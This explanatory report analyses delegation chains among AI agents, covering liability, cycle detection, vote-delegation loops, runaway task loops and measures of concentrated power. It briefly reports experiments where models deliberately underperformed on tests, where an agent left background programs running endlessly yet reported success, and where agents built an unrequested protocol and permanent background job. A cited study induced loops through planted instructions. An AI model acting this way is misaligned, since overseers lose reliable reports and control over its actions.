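DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law. It protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of how a principal behaves, that someone has permission to act for it. If U's firm lets D place orders from the firm's purchasing account, a supplier might hold the firm to an order that U never approved. Mik replies that the doctrine may be redundant, since the user of a tool is liable for it anyway. The doctrine also depends on the outsider perceiving two parties, whereas a customer may see a shopping bot as simply part of the shop. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*,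 a Canadian tribunal treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik expects the doctrine to be even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other, which is the usual case further down a chain.

If AI systems were treated as legal agents, a principal would also be deemed to know what its agent knows, where the facts matter to the agent's duties. DeMott thinks this could simplify litigation. Mik is wary, partly because it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows". In a chain, U could be deemed to know the contents of documents that only D had processed.

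Liability is also harder to assign when a chain crosses company boundaries. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) points out that when one agent selects others while it works, no person has chosen the combination that causes the harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. The law doesn't settle how three companies should share liability when their agents interact. One of Srinivasan's suggestions is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. This would put A's developer in much the same position as a human agent who appoints a subagent, without treating A as a person.

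Boddy and colleagues consider AI agents whose principal is untraceable or does not exist, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). The delegation graph for such agents has no identifiable root, so following its edges backwards does not lead to anyone who can pay compensation.

### How far the analogy with people goes

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw heavily on research about human organisations. They borrow the idea of span of control, the number of subordinates a manager can supervise effectively, to ask how many AI agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing errors. This is the overload problem in Aghion and Tirole's model. They also borrow the zone of indifference, the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. An AI agent may accept any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a slightly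 wrong instruction can pass down the whole chain without being questioned. They want agents to stop and query ambiguous requests, but caution that people who receive too many queries start approving them without reading them.

Their approach to liability resembles subagency. If D's work harms U, U claims against A, A against C, and C against D, each under its own agreement. They recognise that a user cannot realistically audit a delegate many links away, so they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. On DeMott's account, an AI agent has nothing to pay with, so the company operating it would have to accept the liability.

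The analogy is weakest on motives. Tomašev and colleagues say most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may pursue a badly specified goal. They also cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests, and they expect ordinary conflicts of interest once agents act for many owners. Kolt (2026) finds principal-agent theory useful for identifying problems of information, discretion and loyalty, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. For example, Tomašev and colleagues want delegates to put down deposits they could lose. A deposit gives D's operator a reason to improve D, but it helps only if the operator knows how.

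An AI delegate can also change in ways that a person cannot. Wee, a researcher on AI governance, notes that a company may replace an agent's model, instructions and tools while keeping its account and spending limit the same. The new version then holds authority that nobody decided to give it. By law, a human agent's authority can lapse when circumstances change, but software keeps using its credentials unless someone has built in a check.

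Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic than Kolt. They argue that ordinary software engineering, particularly the separation between programs that make requests and servers that answer them, addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. Their argument is persuasive for scope, because a bank's server can refuse any payment above €500 whatever D is trying to do, whereas an employer often has to sue after the money has gone. But a €400 payment to the wrong hotel would pass the same check. Detecting that error requires judging what U wanted, the task at which Patil's *SentinelAgent* was weakest.

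## Cycles: how they are found and what they do to votes, permissions and tasks

Finding a cycle is easier than judging whether a payment serves U's intent, because it only requires knowing which edges exist. A computer with the whole graph can do it quickly. Whether the cycle does any harm depends on what the parties are delegating.

### Finding a cycle

Cycles are easiest to find in vote delegation, because each member names at most one delegate. The software starts from any member, follows the delegations from one member to the next, and marks everyone it passes. If it reaches someone it has already marked on the same walk, it has found a cycle. If it reaches someone who has named nobody, or whom it checked on an earlier walk, it can stop and start again from a member it hasn't checked. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of members.

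Permissions and tasks need a more general method, because one agent can delegate to several others. The computer scientist Robert Tarjan published a standard one in 1972. It finds strongly connected components, which are groups in which every party can reach every other by following the arrows. Any group of two or more contains a cycle, and every cycle lies inside one group. (Software has to check separately for a party that delegates to itself.)

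Suppose D authorises C to settle unmatched bills, which adds D → C to the firm's five edges. Tarjan's algorithm explores the graph depth-first, following each path as far as possible before backing up. It numbers the parties as it reaches them and treats each one as open until it has assigned that party to a group. For each party, it also records the lowest-numbered open party to which it has found a path back.

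1. The algorithm starts at U (1) and follows edges to A (2), C (3) and D (4).
2. D's only edge leads to C, which is still open, so the algorithm notes 3 for D.
3. It returns to C, which has no other edges. C's lowest number is its own, 3, so C and the open party numbered after it, D, form a group.
4. It returns to A, which has no way back to U, so A forms a group alone.
5. It returns to U and follows the remaining edge to B (5). B's edge leads to C, whose group is already complete, so B forms a group alone, and so does U.

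The algorithm finds the cycle between C and D by following each of the six edges once. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of parties plus the number of edges. Listing every cycle separately can take far longer. For example, ten agents that have all delegated to one another form a single group that contains 1,112,073 cycles.

Software can also refuse an edge that would close a cycle. Before adding x → y, it checks whether y already reaches x. If C → D exists and someone tries to add D → C, the software searches from C, finds D after one step and refuses. The database must check and add the edge in one operation. Otherwise two servers could add C → D and D → C at the same moment, because neither would find an existing path.

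If C lets D make payments and D lets C read bank statements, the arrows form a loop, but neither permission is passed all the way round it. To avoid false alarms, the software has to search for cycles separately for each permission.

All these methods need the whole graph, and perhaps no one has it when a chain crosses company boundaries. Suppose C, D and another agent, E, belong to three different companies, and authority runs from C to D to E and back to C. C's company has records of C → D and E → C, since its own agent made one grant and received the other, but it has no record of D → E. The other two companies are also each missing one edge.

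Distributed databases have a similar problem when transactions wait for one another in a loop, and some detect it by passing a probe from each waiting transaction to the one it is waiting for. C's company could send D's company a probe with a unique identifier, and each company would forward it along its own agent's grants. If the probe came back to C, there would be a loop. The companies would not have to publish their graphs, but a company that failed to forward the probe would hide the loop from the others.

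### Votes: the dispute over lost ballots

If each participant must either vote or delegate, a cycle discards the votes of its members and of everyone whose chain leads to it. Christoff and Grossi (2018) analyse such a system in *Liquid Democracy*.

Christoff and Grossi also calculated how often this would leave an association with no votes. On a yes-or-no question, each of n members has n + 1 options, which are to vote yes, vote no, or delegate to one of the n − 1 other members. If every combination of choices is equally likely, each member delegates with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), and all of them delegate with probability ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ⁿ. This is about 13.2% for five members, and it approaches 1/e², or 13.5%, as the association grows. If members could only vote yes, vote no or abstain, the probability that everyone abstained would shrink towards zero.

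Christoff and Grossi warn that the figure is not a realistic estimate. Their assumption implies that fewer than two members vote directly on average, even in an association of a million. They suggest using election data to find out whether large numbers of people ever lose their vote because of cycles.

In LiquidFeedback, delegations are suspendible, so a member can set a default delegate and still vote whenever they like. Its developers reject the premise that a member who delegates will not vote. In *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2022) call a cycle a "compound endpoint" because any member of the cycle can cast all the votes that lead to it.

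In a five-member association, U delegates to A, A to B, B to C, and C to D. If D delegates to nobody and only C votes, C casts four votes and D's is lost. If D instead delegates to C, completing a cycle, and only C votes, C casts all five. If C and D both vote, C casts four and D casts one, with or without the cycle. D's delegation therefore makes a difference only when C votes and D does not, in which case D's vote is counted instead of lost.

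Behrens and colleagues report that some active members create cycles deliberately as a fallback. Grossi and Nitsche's *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) adds that these deliberate cycles are usually short and that long ones are more likely to be accidental. Neither paper gives the number of cycles of each kind. Nitsche, who co-wrote both papers, helped to develop LiquidFeedback and so has both inside knowledge of the system and a stake in it.

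### When members choose to form a cycle

Brill and colleagues built a model to find out whether self-interested members would form such loops. In their default delegation model, each member names a fallback delegate before knowing who will vote. Member i then votes with probability pᵢ, independently of everyone else. If i doesn't vote, the ballot passes along the chain to the first person who does. The ballot is lost if nobody on the chain votes, which happens with probability

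(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ),

where the chain has k members, including the one whose ballot it is, and each counts once even if the chain is a loop.

If every member votes with probability 0.3, a member with no delegate loses their vote 70% of the time. Two members who name each other each lose theirs 49% of the time, and three members in a cycle each lose theirs 34.3% of the time. If the third member named no one, the first would still lose their vote 34.3% of the time, but the second would lose theirs 49% of the time and the third 70%.

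These figures hold only if members decide independently whether to vote. Like-minded friends may all skip the same dull questions. If three members always voted or stayed away together, each would lose their vote 70% of the time, the same as without the cycle.

The fewest ballots would be lost if the entire electorate formed one loop, but members also care about who casts their ballots. Brill and colleagues place each member on a line of political opinion and give each a tolerance, the greatest distance at which they would accept a representative. A member's benefit is the tolerance minus the distance to whoever casts the ballot, or zero if the ballot is lost. A member would therefore rather lose a vote than have it cast by somebody beyond their tolerance.

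They then look for equilibria, sets of choices in which no member could do better by changing only their own delegate. They prove that in any equilibrium, every connected group of two or more members contains exactly one cycle, given two assumptions. The first is that acceptance is mutual, so if one member would accept another as representative, the second would accept the first. The second is that no member is certain to vote or certain not to.

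A group can't contain more than one cycle, because each member has only one outgoing delegation. If it contained none, every chain would end at some member, i, who had delegated to nobody, and at least one other member, j, would have delegated to i. Since i passes votes to no one, j would have done this only if j accepts i. By mutual acceptance, i accepts j too. If i delegated to j, i would gain whenever i stayed away and j voted, so a group with no cycle can't be in equilibrium.

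The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and Brill and colleagues constructed a four-member association that has none. They also simulated 20,000 associations of up to 100 members. Members of the same association all had the same tolerance and revised their choices one at a time. Every run reached an equilibrium, which suggests that equilibria are usually easy to reach, but the simulations did not test the theorem about cycles.

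The researchers also studied cycles outside the theorem's assumptions, in 400 further associations with random tolerances. Nearly every group of two or more members contained a cycle. The cycles averaged 3.9 members in associations of 20 and 5.7 in associations of 200. Members cast 95% to 97% of votes on average. This fell to 86% to 93% when the researchers cut each cycle at a random point, and it was about 50% without any delegation. Most of the benefit therefore came from delegation itself, and the cycles added four to nine percentage points.

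A cycle can also leave members worse off. In one of Brill and colleagues' examples, three members stand at 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88 on the line, each with a tolerance of 0.4. The central member votes 90% of the time and the other two each vote 10% of the time. The group does best when the outer two delegate to the central member, who delegates to nobody. But the central member gains slightly by delegating to the left-hand member, which creates a cycle between them. The right-hand member's vote can then pass through the central member to the left-hand member, who is 0.76 away. The model treats that vote as cast, although the right-hand member would prefer that it not be cast at all. The expected harm to the right-hand member is about 16 times the central member's gain.

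The practitioners' defence also relies on each member naming only one delegate at a time. Some designs let members rank several delegates, so that a vote can go to a second choice if the first leads into a loop. Behrens (2015), in *Circular Delegations*, reports that every such system must either treat delegators and direct voters differently, ignore some members' choices of delegate, or allow cases in which supporting an option counts against it. Behrens considers equal treatment of delegators and direct voters the most important property to keep.

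### Permissions: grants that support each other

A cycle of permissions is harmless as long as some chain from the root reaches it. But if the software checks only for an incoming grant, C and D can keep each other authorised after A and B have both withdrawn, and go on making payments until their grants expire.

Early database designers faced the same problem. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how users of System R, an experimental IBM database, could share their tables. The creator of a table could let others read or change it, and could also let them pass on that right. The system timestamped each grant. When a user lost a grant, the system found the earliest remaining grant of the same right to that user and deleted everything the user had granted before it. If none remained, it deleted all the user's grants. It then did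 the same for everyone who had lost a grant as a result. According to *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997), this removes every later grant that has no other support.

Suppose the firm's database records these grants of the right to make payments, each with permission to pass it on:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 1 | U → A |
| 2 | U → B |
| 3 | A → C |
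| 4 | B → C |
| 5 | C → D |
| 6 | D → C |

If A revokes its grant, C's earliest remaining grant is B's, from time 4. C authorised D at time 5, so C's grant to D survives. If B then revokes its grant as well, C has only D's grant, from time 6. C's grant to D is older, so it cannot have depended on D's grant, and the system deletes it. D now has no incoming grant, so the system deletes D's grant to C too. Neither C nor D can make payments any more.

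Timestamps work here because a grant can depend only on an earlier one. If each grant in a loop depended on the one before it, each would have to be older than the next, and therefore older than itself, which is impossible.

Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, found a flaw in the original scheme. The scheme stored at most one grant of each type between the same two users, so it did not record repeated grants, and some users could lose rights they should have kept. Suppose A, using a grant from U, authorises C at time 3. B also authorises A at time 7, and A authorises C again at time 8. If U then revokes its grant to A, C should keep its authority, because A still held B's grant at time 8. A system that had stored only the grant from time 3 would delete it and leave C with no authority. Fagin modified the mechanism to keep every grant with its own timestamp and proved the modified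 version correct. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, describe the basic mechanism as essentially unchanged in later databases.

Another method ignores the order of the grants and searches from the root after every revocation. If A and B have both withdrawn, a search from U reaches neither C nor D, so both lose their authority. Liu and colleagues use this policy in *VERA*, and it can give a different result from the timestamp rule. Suppose B had authorised C at time 7 instead of 4, and only A revoked. Under the timestamp rule, D would lose its authority, because C authorised D before B authorised C. A search from U would find a path to D through B and C, so D would keep its authority.

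The timestamp rule also needs a reliable order of events. A single database can number its grants in order, but the clocks of several companies may differ by a few seconds. If C's clock is slow, C's grant to D may seem older than the grant that supports it, and the system may later delete C's grant by mistake.

Expiry dates limit the damage from an undetected loop. Suppose C's original grant ends on Friday. Under attenuation, C can't give D authority beyond Friday, and D can't give C any beyond that date. They can't keep each other authorised past Friday by renewing their grants, as long as the software checks each new grant's expiry date against that of the grant it derives from. If the software just adds seven days at every renewal, the loop can last forever.

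### Tasks: work that never ends

When agents delegate tasks in a loop, they can keep using paid computing time without finishing the job. Some loops are deliberate, such as when one agent writes a report and another sends it back for correction. Cycles appear in 29 of 47 workflow graphs taken from programs built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for agents. Whether or not a loop is deliberate, something needs to stop it if the agents don't.

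Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 public agent programs for loops without an effective limit. Their tool converts each program into a graph of model calls, tool calls and handovers, and finds the graph's strongly connected components. It then checks whether each loop can repeat something costly and whether a limit covers it. The tool found 340 candidates. A language model helped discard unlikely ones, leaving 74, and reviewers confirmed 68 of these in 47 programs.

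Of the 68 failures, 14 were conversations among several agents with no turn limit. In others, a single agent kept retrying a failed step or calling the same tool. For instance, an assistant in NVIDIA's collection of AI blueprints calls the model again whenever it gets an empty answer, with no limit on the number of attempts.

The 47 programs are 0.7% of those searched, but the true share could be higher because the tool misses agents that keep talking without making progress unless the flaw is visible in the code. The tool also examines programs without running them, so the results show that endless loops are possible, but not how often they occur or how much they cost.

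*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that could use email, files and the chat service Discord. Someone who did not own the agents tried four ways of trapping them in a loop. In the first, an agent called Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, each check altered the file that Ash was watching. Ash handed the job to two background programs with no stopping condition, and reported success. In the third, Ash and another agent, Flux, discussed their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for a twin's, but sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

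The outsider succeeded on the fourth attempt by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which companies usually charge for language models. That is less than half of what a coding agent used, on average, to analyse a single program in Hou and colleagues' tests. But the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a permanent background job to check for messages from Ash.

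Somebody would have had to monitor the messages to detect this loop. The outsider had created it just by sending the two agents instructions. Neither agent had granted the other any authority, so searching the firm's permissions would not have found it.

Monitoring can also raise false alarms. The researchers designed the experiment after an incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other. The agents' owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

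Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider than this one experiment. *Agents of Chaos* cites Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges and runaway token use across seven multi-agent frameworks. It also cites research in which planted instructions induced endless loops of actions with a success rate above 80%.

Token use can rise much faster than it did for Ash and Flux if the agents resend the whole conversation each time. Suppose each round adds 500 tokens. After 100 rounds, the conversation is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,525,000 tokens. Hou and colleagues judged that 19 of the 68 failures could fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once.

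### Hop limits and budgets

Computer networks use hop limits to stop messages from circulating forever. Each message carries a number that every router reduces by one, and the router that reduces it to zero discards the message. Agents can do the same with tasks. If C sends D a job with a limit of six, D can return it with a limit of five, and after six handovers the agent holding it must stop and report to U. No company needs to know the whole route, so this works even when nobody can detect the loop. However, every agent has to pass on the reduced number, because the count starts again if D presents the work as a new job.

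A hop limit restricts the length of a chain but not the number of branches. If every agent passes the job to two others, a limit of six allows 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 handovers. A shared budget for the whole job limits total spending across all branches. If U allows €10 and each agent divides what it receives among its delegates, the agents together cannot spend more than €10.

Most agent frameworks already offer limits on turns, retries or repeated calls, according to Hou and colleagues, but developers leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, a firm may limit D to ten turns each time C calls it. If C can call D again whenever it rejects the answer, D can still run forever, so a limit has to cover C's repeated calls as well. A loop that ends only when the model reports that the job is finished also needs a limit, because the model may never do so.

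Neither a hop limit nor a budget for computing time prevents a harmful action from being repeated before the limit is reached. If D pays the supplier every time the job comes back, U loses money on the second payment, long before the sixth handover. D therefore needs to check the job's identifier against its list of past payments before paying.

### Which cycles to prevent

Only loops with no path from a root need preventing. A firm can stop them by checking for such a path whenever an agent uses a permission. A chain across several companies will also need short expiry dates, because no one company can check the whole path. A firm could instead refuse every permission that would close a loop. This would be simple and would usually do little harm, since C gains nothing from D that it did not already have, but it can block useful backups. If U also authorises D directly, D's grant to C gives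 C an independent source of authority, and C should be able to continue when A and B withdraw.

Banning cycles in task delegation would remove many useful exchanges, such as a reviewer returning a draft. The firm should instead require a limit on every loop before the agents start work, and monitor the loops for repetition. A reviewer that returns the same draft three times with the same comment probably needs a person's help, even if half the budget is left.

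A platform needs to prevent voting cycles only if members who delegate cannot also vote. If delegations are suspendible, so that members can still vote themselves, cutting cycles would discard votes that members had arranged to save. The platform can instead watch for cycles in which nobody has voted as the deadline approaches and remind their members to vote. It should also tell members when they are in a long cycle, since they may not have meant to join it and may not want everyone in it to vote on their behalf.

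## Measures of concentrated power in delegation graphs

A graph with no cycles can still give one member most of the votes. Researchers measure this concentration with tools from economics, antitrust law and game theory, and these measures can give very different results for the same graph.

For example, an association has ten members with one vote each. Members a, b and c delegate to d, members d and f delegate to e, and g delegates to h. In a ballot, only e, h, i and j vote directly. Member e casts six votes (e's own and those of a, b, c, d and f), h casts two, and i and j cast one each.

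### Shares of the vote

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². For the association it is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42.

The index is 1 if one party holds everything and 1/n if n parties hold equal shares, so its reciprocal is an "effective number" of parties. Here the reciprocal is 1/0.42, or about 2.4, so the votes are about as concentrated as if 2.4 members held equal shares. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, and e alone accounts for 0.36 of the 0.42.

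The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties who together control a system. Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization*, with a threshold of 51%. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), a study of organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, applies it to voting power and sets the threshold at more than 50%. If the shares are in descending order, the coefficient is the smallest k for which s₁ + … + sₖ > 0.5. For the association it is 1, because e holds 60% of the votes. If decisions needed three-quarters of the votes, e would need h's support and the coefficient would be 2.

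Because the coefficient is a whole number, it can stay the same through large changes and then jump after a small one. It would be 1 whether e held 51% of the votes or 99%. But if f voted directly, e would hold exactly half the votes and the coefficient would double to 2, while the HHI would fall by about a quarter, to 0.32.

A group can also win with far fewer votes than the coefficient implies if others don't vote. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the largest holders have 12.6% of an organisation's tokens. If half of all tokens go unused and the smaller holders who vote favour a proposal by two to one, these smaller holders cast about 24.9% of all tokens in favour and 12.5% against. The largest holders can then defeat the proposal by voting no.

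The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, compares every member with every other. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of a blockchain network for AI, gives the formula as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of votes member i casts and x̄ is the average. It is 0 if everyone is equal and approaches 1 if one member of a large group holds everything. Six members of the association cast no votes, so the ten values are 6, 2, 1, 1 and six zeros. The differences between pairs add up to 76, and the formula counts each pair twice, which makes 152. The average is 1, so G = 152/(2 × 10² × 1) = 0.76.

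If an analyst includes only the four members who vote, the average rises to 2.5 and G = 32/(2 × 4² × 2.5) = 0.40, although the ballot is the same. The HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient are the same for both groups, because members with no votes add nothing to either calculation. A Gini coefficient therefore means little unless the analyst states whom it covers. Srinivasan and Lee ran into this problem when they measured ownership of Bitcoin. Including everyone on Earth gave a figure above 0.99, so they counted only accounts worth more than about $500,000, a cut-off they called imperfect. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) avoids the problem by reporting separate figures for token holders, delegates and delegates who have voted.

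A group can also have a high Gini coefficient but a low HHI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.881 for 740 organisations in computing and hardware, but an HHI of 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal organisations. A small minority holds most of the total, but no single organisation dominates that minority. Conversely, if two members split all the votes equally, the Gini coefficient between them is 0 and the HHI is 0.5.

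Changes in group size can also move the two kinds of measure in different directions. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) measured how groups of language-model agents divided reasoning effort rather than authority. As groups grew from 8 agents to 512, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The effective number of contributors rose from about 7 to about 328, but fell from 88% to 64% of the group.

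### Power to decide the result

A voter's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to decide. If the association needs six votes to pass a motion, e can pass one alone with its 60% of the votes. The other three voters cannot pass or block anything even if they unite, so e has all the power and h has none, despite holding 20% of the votes.

Two indices from game theory measure this. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, review both. The Banzhaf index considers every possible coalition of the other parties and counts how often a given party would turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it:

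Banzhaf index of i = (coalitions that i turns from losing to winning) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The Shapley-Shubik index imagines the parties joining one at a time in every possible order. The pivotal party is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold:

Shapley-Shubik index of i = (orders in which i is pivotal) / n!.

With a threshold of six votes, e scores 1 on both indices and everyone else scores 0.

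Suppose the association raises the threshold to seven, so that e needs the support of any one other voter. Members h, i and j can form eight coalitions, including the empty one, and e turns seven of them into winners, which gives e a Banzhaf index of 0.875. The other three each score 0.125. On the Shapley-Shubik index, e is pivotal in the 18 of 24 orders in which e does not come first, and scores 0.75. The others score about 0.083 each. On both indices, h has the same power as i despite casting twice as many votes, because e needs only one extra vote from either.

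The raw Banzhaf scores add up to 1.25, so researchers often rescale them to add up to 1, which gives e 0.70. The Banzhaf index assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, while the Shapley-Shubik index, which gives e 0.75, assumes that all orderings of the members are, and neither figure is the true one. Both indices measure the power that the rules and weights give a member before anything is known about the members' opinions.

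### Members who pass votes on

Every measure so far gives d a score of zero, or counts d as holding no votes, because d did not vote. But e depends on d for four of its six votes. If d had voted directly, d would have cast those four and e only two. Abeltino and colleagues criticise standard concentration indices for leaving out intermediaries like d.

*Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) extends the Banzhaf index to delegation graphs. A coalition can use a member's vote only if it contains that member, the final delegate and everyone on the chain between them. If a's chain runs through d to e, for example, a coalition of a and e without d has e's vote but not a's.

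For each member of the association, the other nine can form 512 coalitions. With a threshold of six, member e turns 151 of these from losing to winning and d turns 135, so they score 0.295 and 0.264. Member h scores 0.123, less than half of d's score, although h voted and d did not.

Zhang and Grossi proved that delegating never raises the delegator's own score and that nobody scores higher than the person they delegate to. They also found that scores depend on the shape of the graph as well as the number of votes. In one example, a group of four needs three votes to pass a motion. The final delegate scores 1/2 if the other three members delegate to them directly, but 1/4 if the four form a chain, because the final delegate then receives the other three votes through one neighbour.

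Checking every coalition is difficult because the number of coalitions doubles with each extra member. An association of 30 has about 537 million to check for each member. In their simulations of 30 voters, Zhang and Grossi instead drew 15,000 coalitions at random for each estimate, which kept the error within 0.011 with 95% probability.

Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert (2023), in *Measuring a Priori Voting Power*, studied a related measure for elections in which nobody has yet decided whether to vote or delegate. They proved that calculating it exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known polynomial-time solution, even when voters' weights are small enough that the ordinary Banzhaf index is practical to compute. They also note that random sampling easily gives good estimates. Computational difficulty is therefore a weaker objection to using these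 indices on a platform, which would probably need only approximate values.

### Expected voting weight

Grossi and colleagues avoid coalitions altogether in their August 2026 paper. They assume that each member who has named a delegate relies on that delegate with probability p and otherwise votes directly. A vote travels two steps along a chain only if two members in a row stay away, which has probability p², and so on. If each member names at most one delegate, a member's expected voting weight is

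1 + p^k₁ + p^k₂ + …,

with one term for every other member whose delegations lead there. Each k is the number of steps between that member and the one being scored.

Two members are one step from e and three are two steps away, so if p is 0.5, e scores 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.75. Three members are one step from d, so d scores 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. When the calculation includes the chance of direct voting, the intermediary d scores almost as high as the endpoint e, although their nominal weights are 4 and 6.

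Comparing ballots in which d votes with ballots in which d does not shows why. When d votes, d casts 2.5 votes on average and e casts 1.5. When d does not vote, e casts 4 on average. e's score is the mean of 1.5 and 4, which is 2.75.

The table compares the measures for each member. The two Banzhaf columns are for a motion that needs six votes to pass, and the last column uses p = 0.5.

| Member | Nominal weight | Votes cast today | Banzhaf | Banzhaf with delegations | Expected voting weight |
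|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.295 | 2.75 |
| d | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.264 | 2.5 |
| h | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.123 | 1.5 |
| i, j | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0.084 each | 1 each |
| f | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.084 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0.068 each | 1 each |
| g | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 1 |

The expected weights add up to 13.75, although the association has only ten votes, because a vote that passes through d to e counts towards the weights of both. They are therefore not shares and should not be put into the HHI. Since d votes only half the time, d casts an average of 1.25 votes per ballot, half of d's expected weight.

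Grossi and colleagues prove that when each member names at most one delegate, expected voting weight is identical to random walk decay centrality, a measure from network science. This measure is closely related to PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Both model a person who starts at a page, follows a link with probability p and otherwise stops. A vote moves along a chain of delegations in the same way. PageRank counts every visit to a page, whereas random walk decay centrality counts only the first.

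In a graph without cycles, no walk can visit the same node twice, so the two measures agree and both give e 2.75. With cycles, they can differ widely. Suppose i and j name each other as delegates and p is 0.9. Random walk decay gives each of them 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. PageRank counts a vote again each time it returns, so the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … converges to 10, although neither can cast more than two votes. In a loop of five, PageRank still gives each member 10, while random walk decay gives 4.1.

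Members could exploit this by forming a loop. If j already delegates to i, i can raise their own PageRank from 1.9 to 10 by delegating back to j, without gaining any supporters. Their random walk decay score stays at 1.9. This is a strong reason to prefer random walk decay, since members of real platforms form loops deliberately.

Grossi and colleagues also prove that, in graphs where each member has at most one delegate, random walk decay is the only measure with five particular properties. One is that members cannot change their own score by choosing a different delegate. Another is that if a voter switches from one final delegate to another, the two delegates' combined score stays the same. The proof justifies the formula to anyone who accepts the properties, but none of them concerns the number of votes needed to win. The score of 2.75 is the same whether the association needs six votes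 or nine, so random walk decay cannot replace an index of decisive power.

### Does passing delegations on limit power?

Critics of liquid democracy worry that onward delegation lets votes pile up with a few people. Grossi and colleagues argue that liquid democracy naturally limits power when members can vote directly. If each member delegates with probability p instead of voting directly, a single chain adds p + p² + p³ + … to the expected weight of the person at its end, which never exceeds p/(1 − p), however long the chain. With p at 0.5, a chain of a thousand members adds a thousand to that person's nominal weight but less than one expected vote.

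The calculation is right, but onward delegation still increases e's expected weight. If the association banned it, the votes of a, b and c could not reach e, who would score 2 instead of 2.75. Onward delegation limits e's weight only compared with direct delegation, since e would score 3.5 if a, b and c all named e themselves.

The ceiling also applies to each chain separately, so a member with a thousand direct delegators has an expected weight of 501 when p is 0.5. Branching can remove the ceiling even when most supporters are far away. If everyone in a tree of delegations has two delegators, there are 2ᵏ members k steps from the top. At the same p, each contributes 0.5ᵏ expected votes, so every new level adds one vote to the expected total.

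The result depends on members voting directly quite often. At p = 0.9, e's expected weight is 5.23, close to the nominal 6, and a long chain can add as many as nine votes, rising to 99 at p = 0.99. Fábrega and colleagues describe low participation as widespread in token-based organisations, so nominal weight may be the more realistic guide there.

Whether members decide independently to vote matters at least as much. Suppose a, b, c, d and f are friends who all vote in half of the ballots and all abstain in the other half. Then e casts six votes half the time and one vote the other half. The average number of votes e casts rises only from 2.75 to 3.5, but the probability that e has a majority rises from 0.5⁵, about 3%, to 50%. An association could therefore be safe in one case and dominated by e in the other, with little difference between the averages.

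Grossi and colleagues note that some members may vote more often than others, and that expected voting weight extends to this case. But giving each member their own probability of voting does not account for members who are absent at the same times. A platform with good records could deal with both problems by applying past attendance to the current graph and counting how often anyone would have held a majority.

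### Copied authority, shared owners and information

All these measures assume a fixed number of votes to distribute, but copied permissions have no such total. In the firm described earlier, U, A, B, C and D can all pay bills from the same account. An auditor who assigned each of them a one-fifth share would calculate an HHI of 0.20. If five more agents received the same permission, the HHI would fall to 0.10. Authority would look less concentrated, although ten parties could now empty the account instead of five.

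The Banzhaf index is just as misleading here. Any one party can make a payment, so a party changes the outcome only when nobody else is in the coalition. Each of the five parties scores 1/16, and each of the ten would score 1/512, although each can spend all the money.

It is more useful to count the fewest parties needed to make a payment, and the number of different parties or groups that can make one. The first count is one in both cases. It would rise to two only if no party could pay alone, for example because every payment needed one party to request it and another to approve it. This approach keeps the idea behind the Nakamoto coefficient without using shares. Chen and colleagues base their measurements of agent software on a similar idea.

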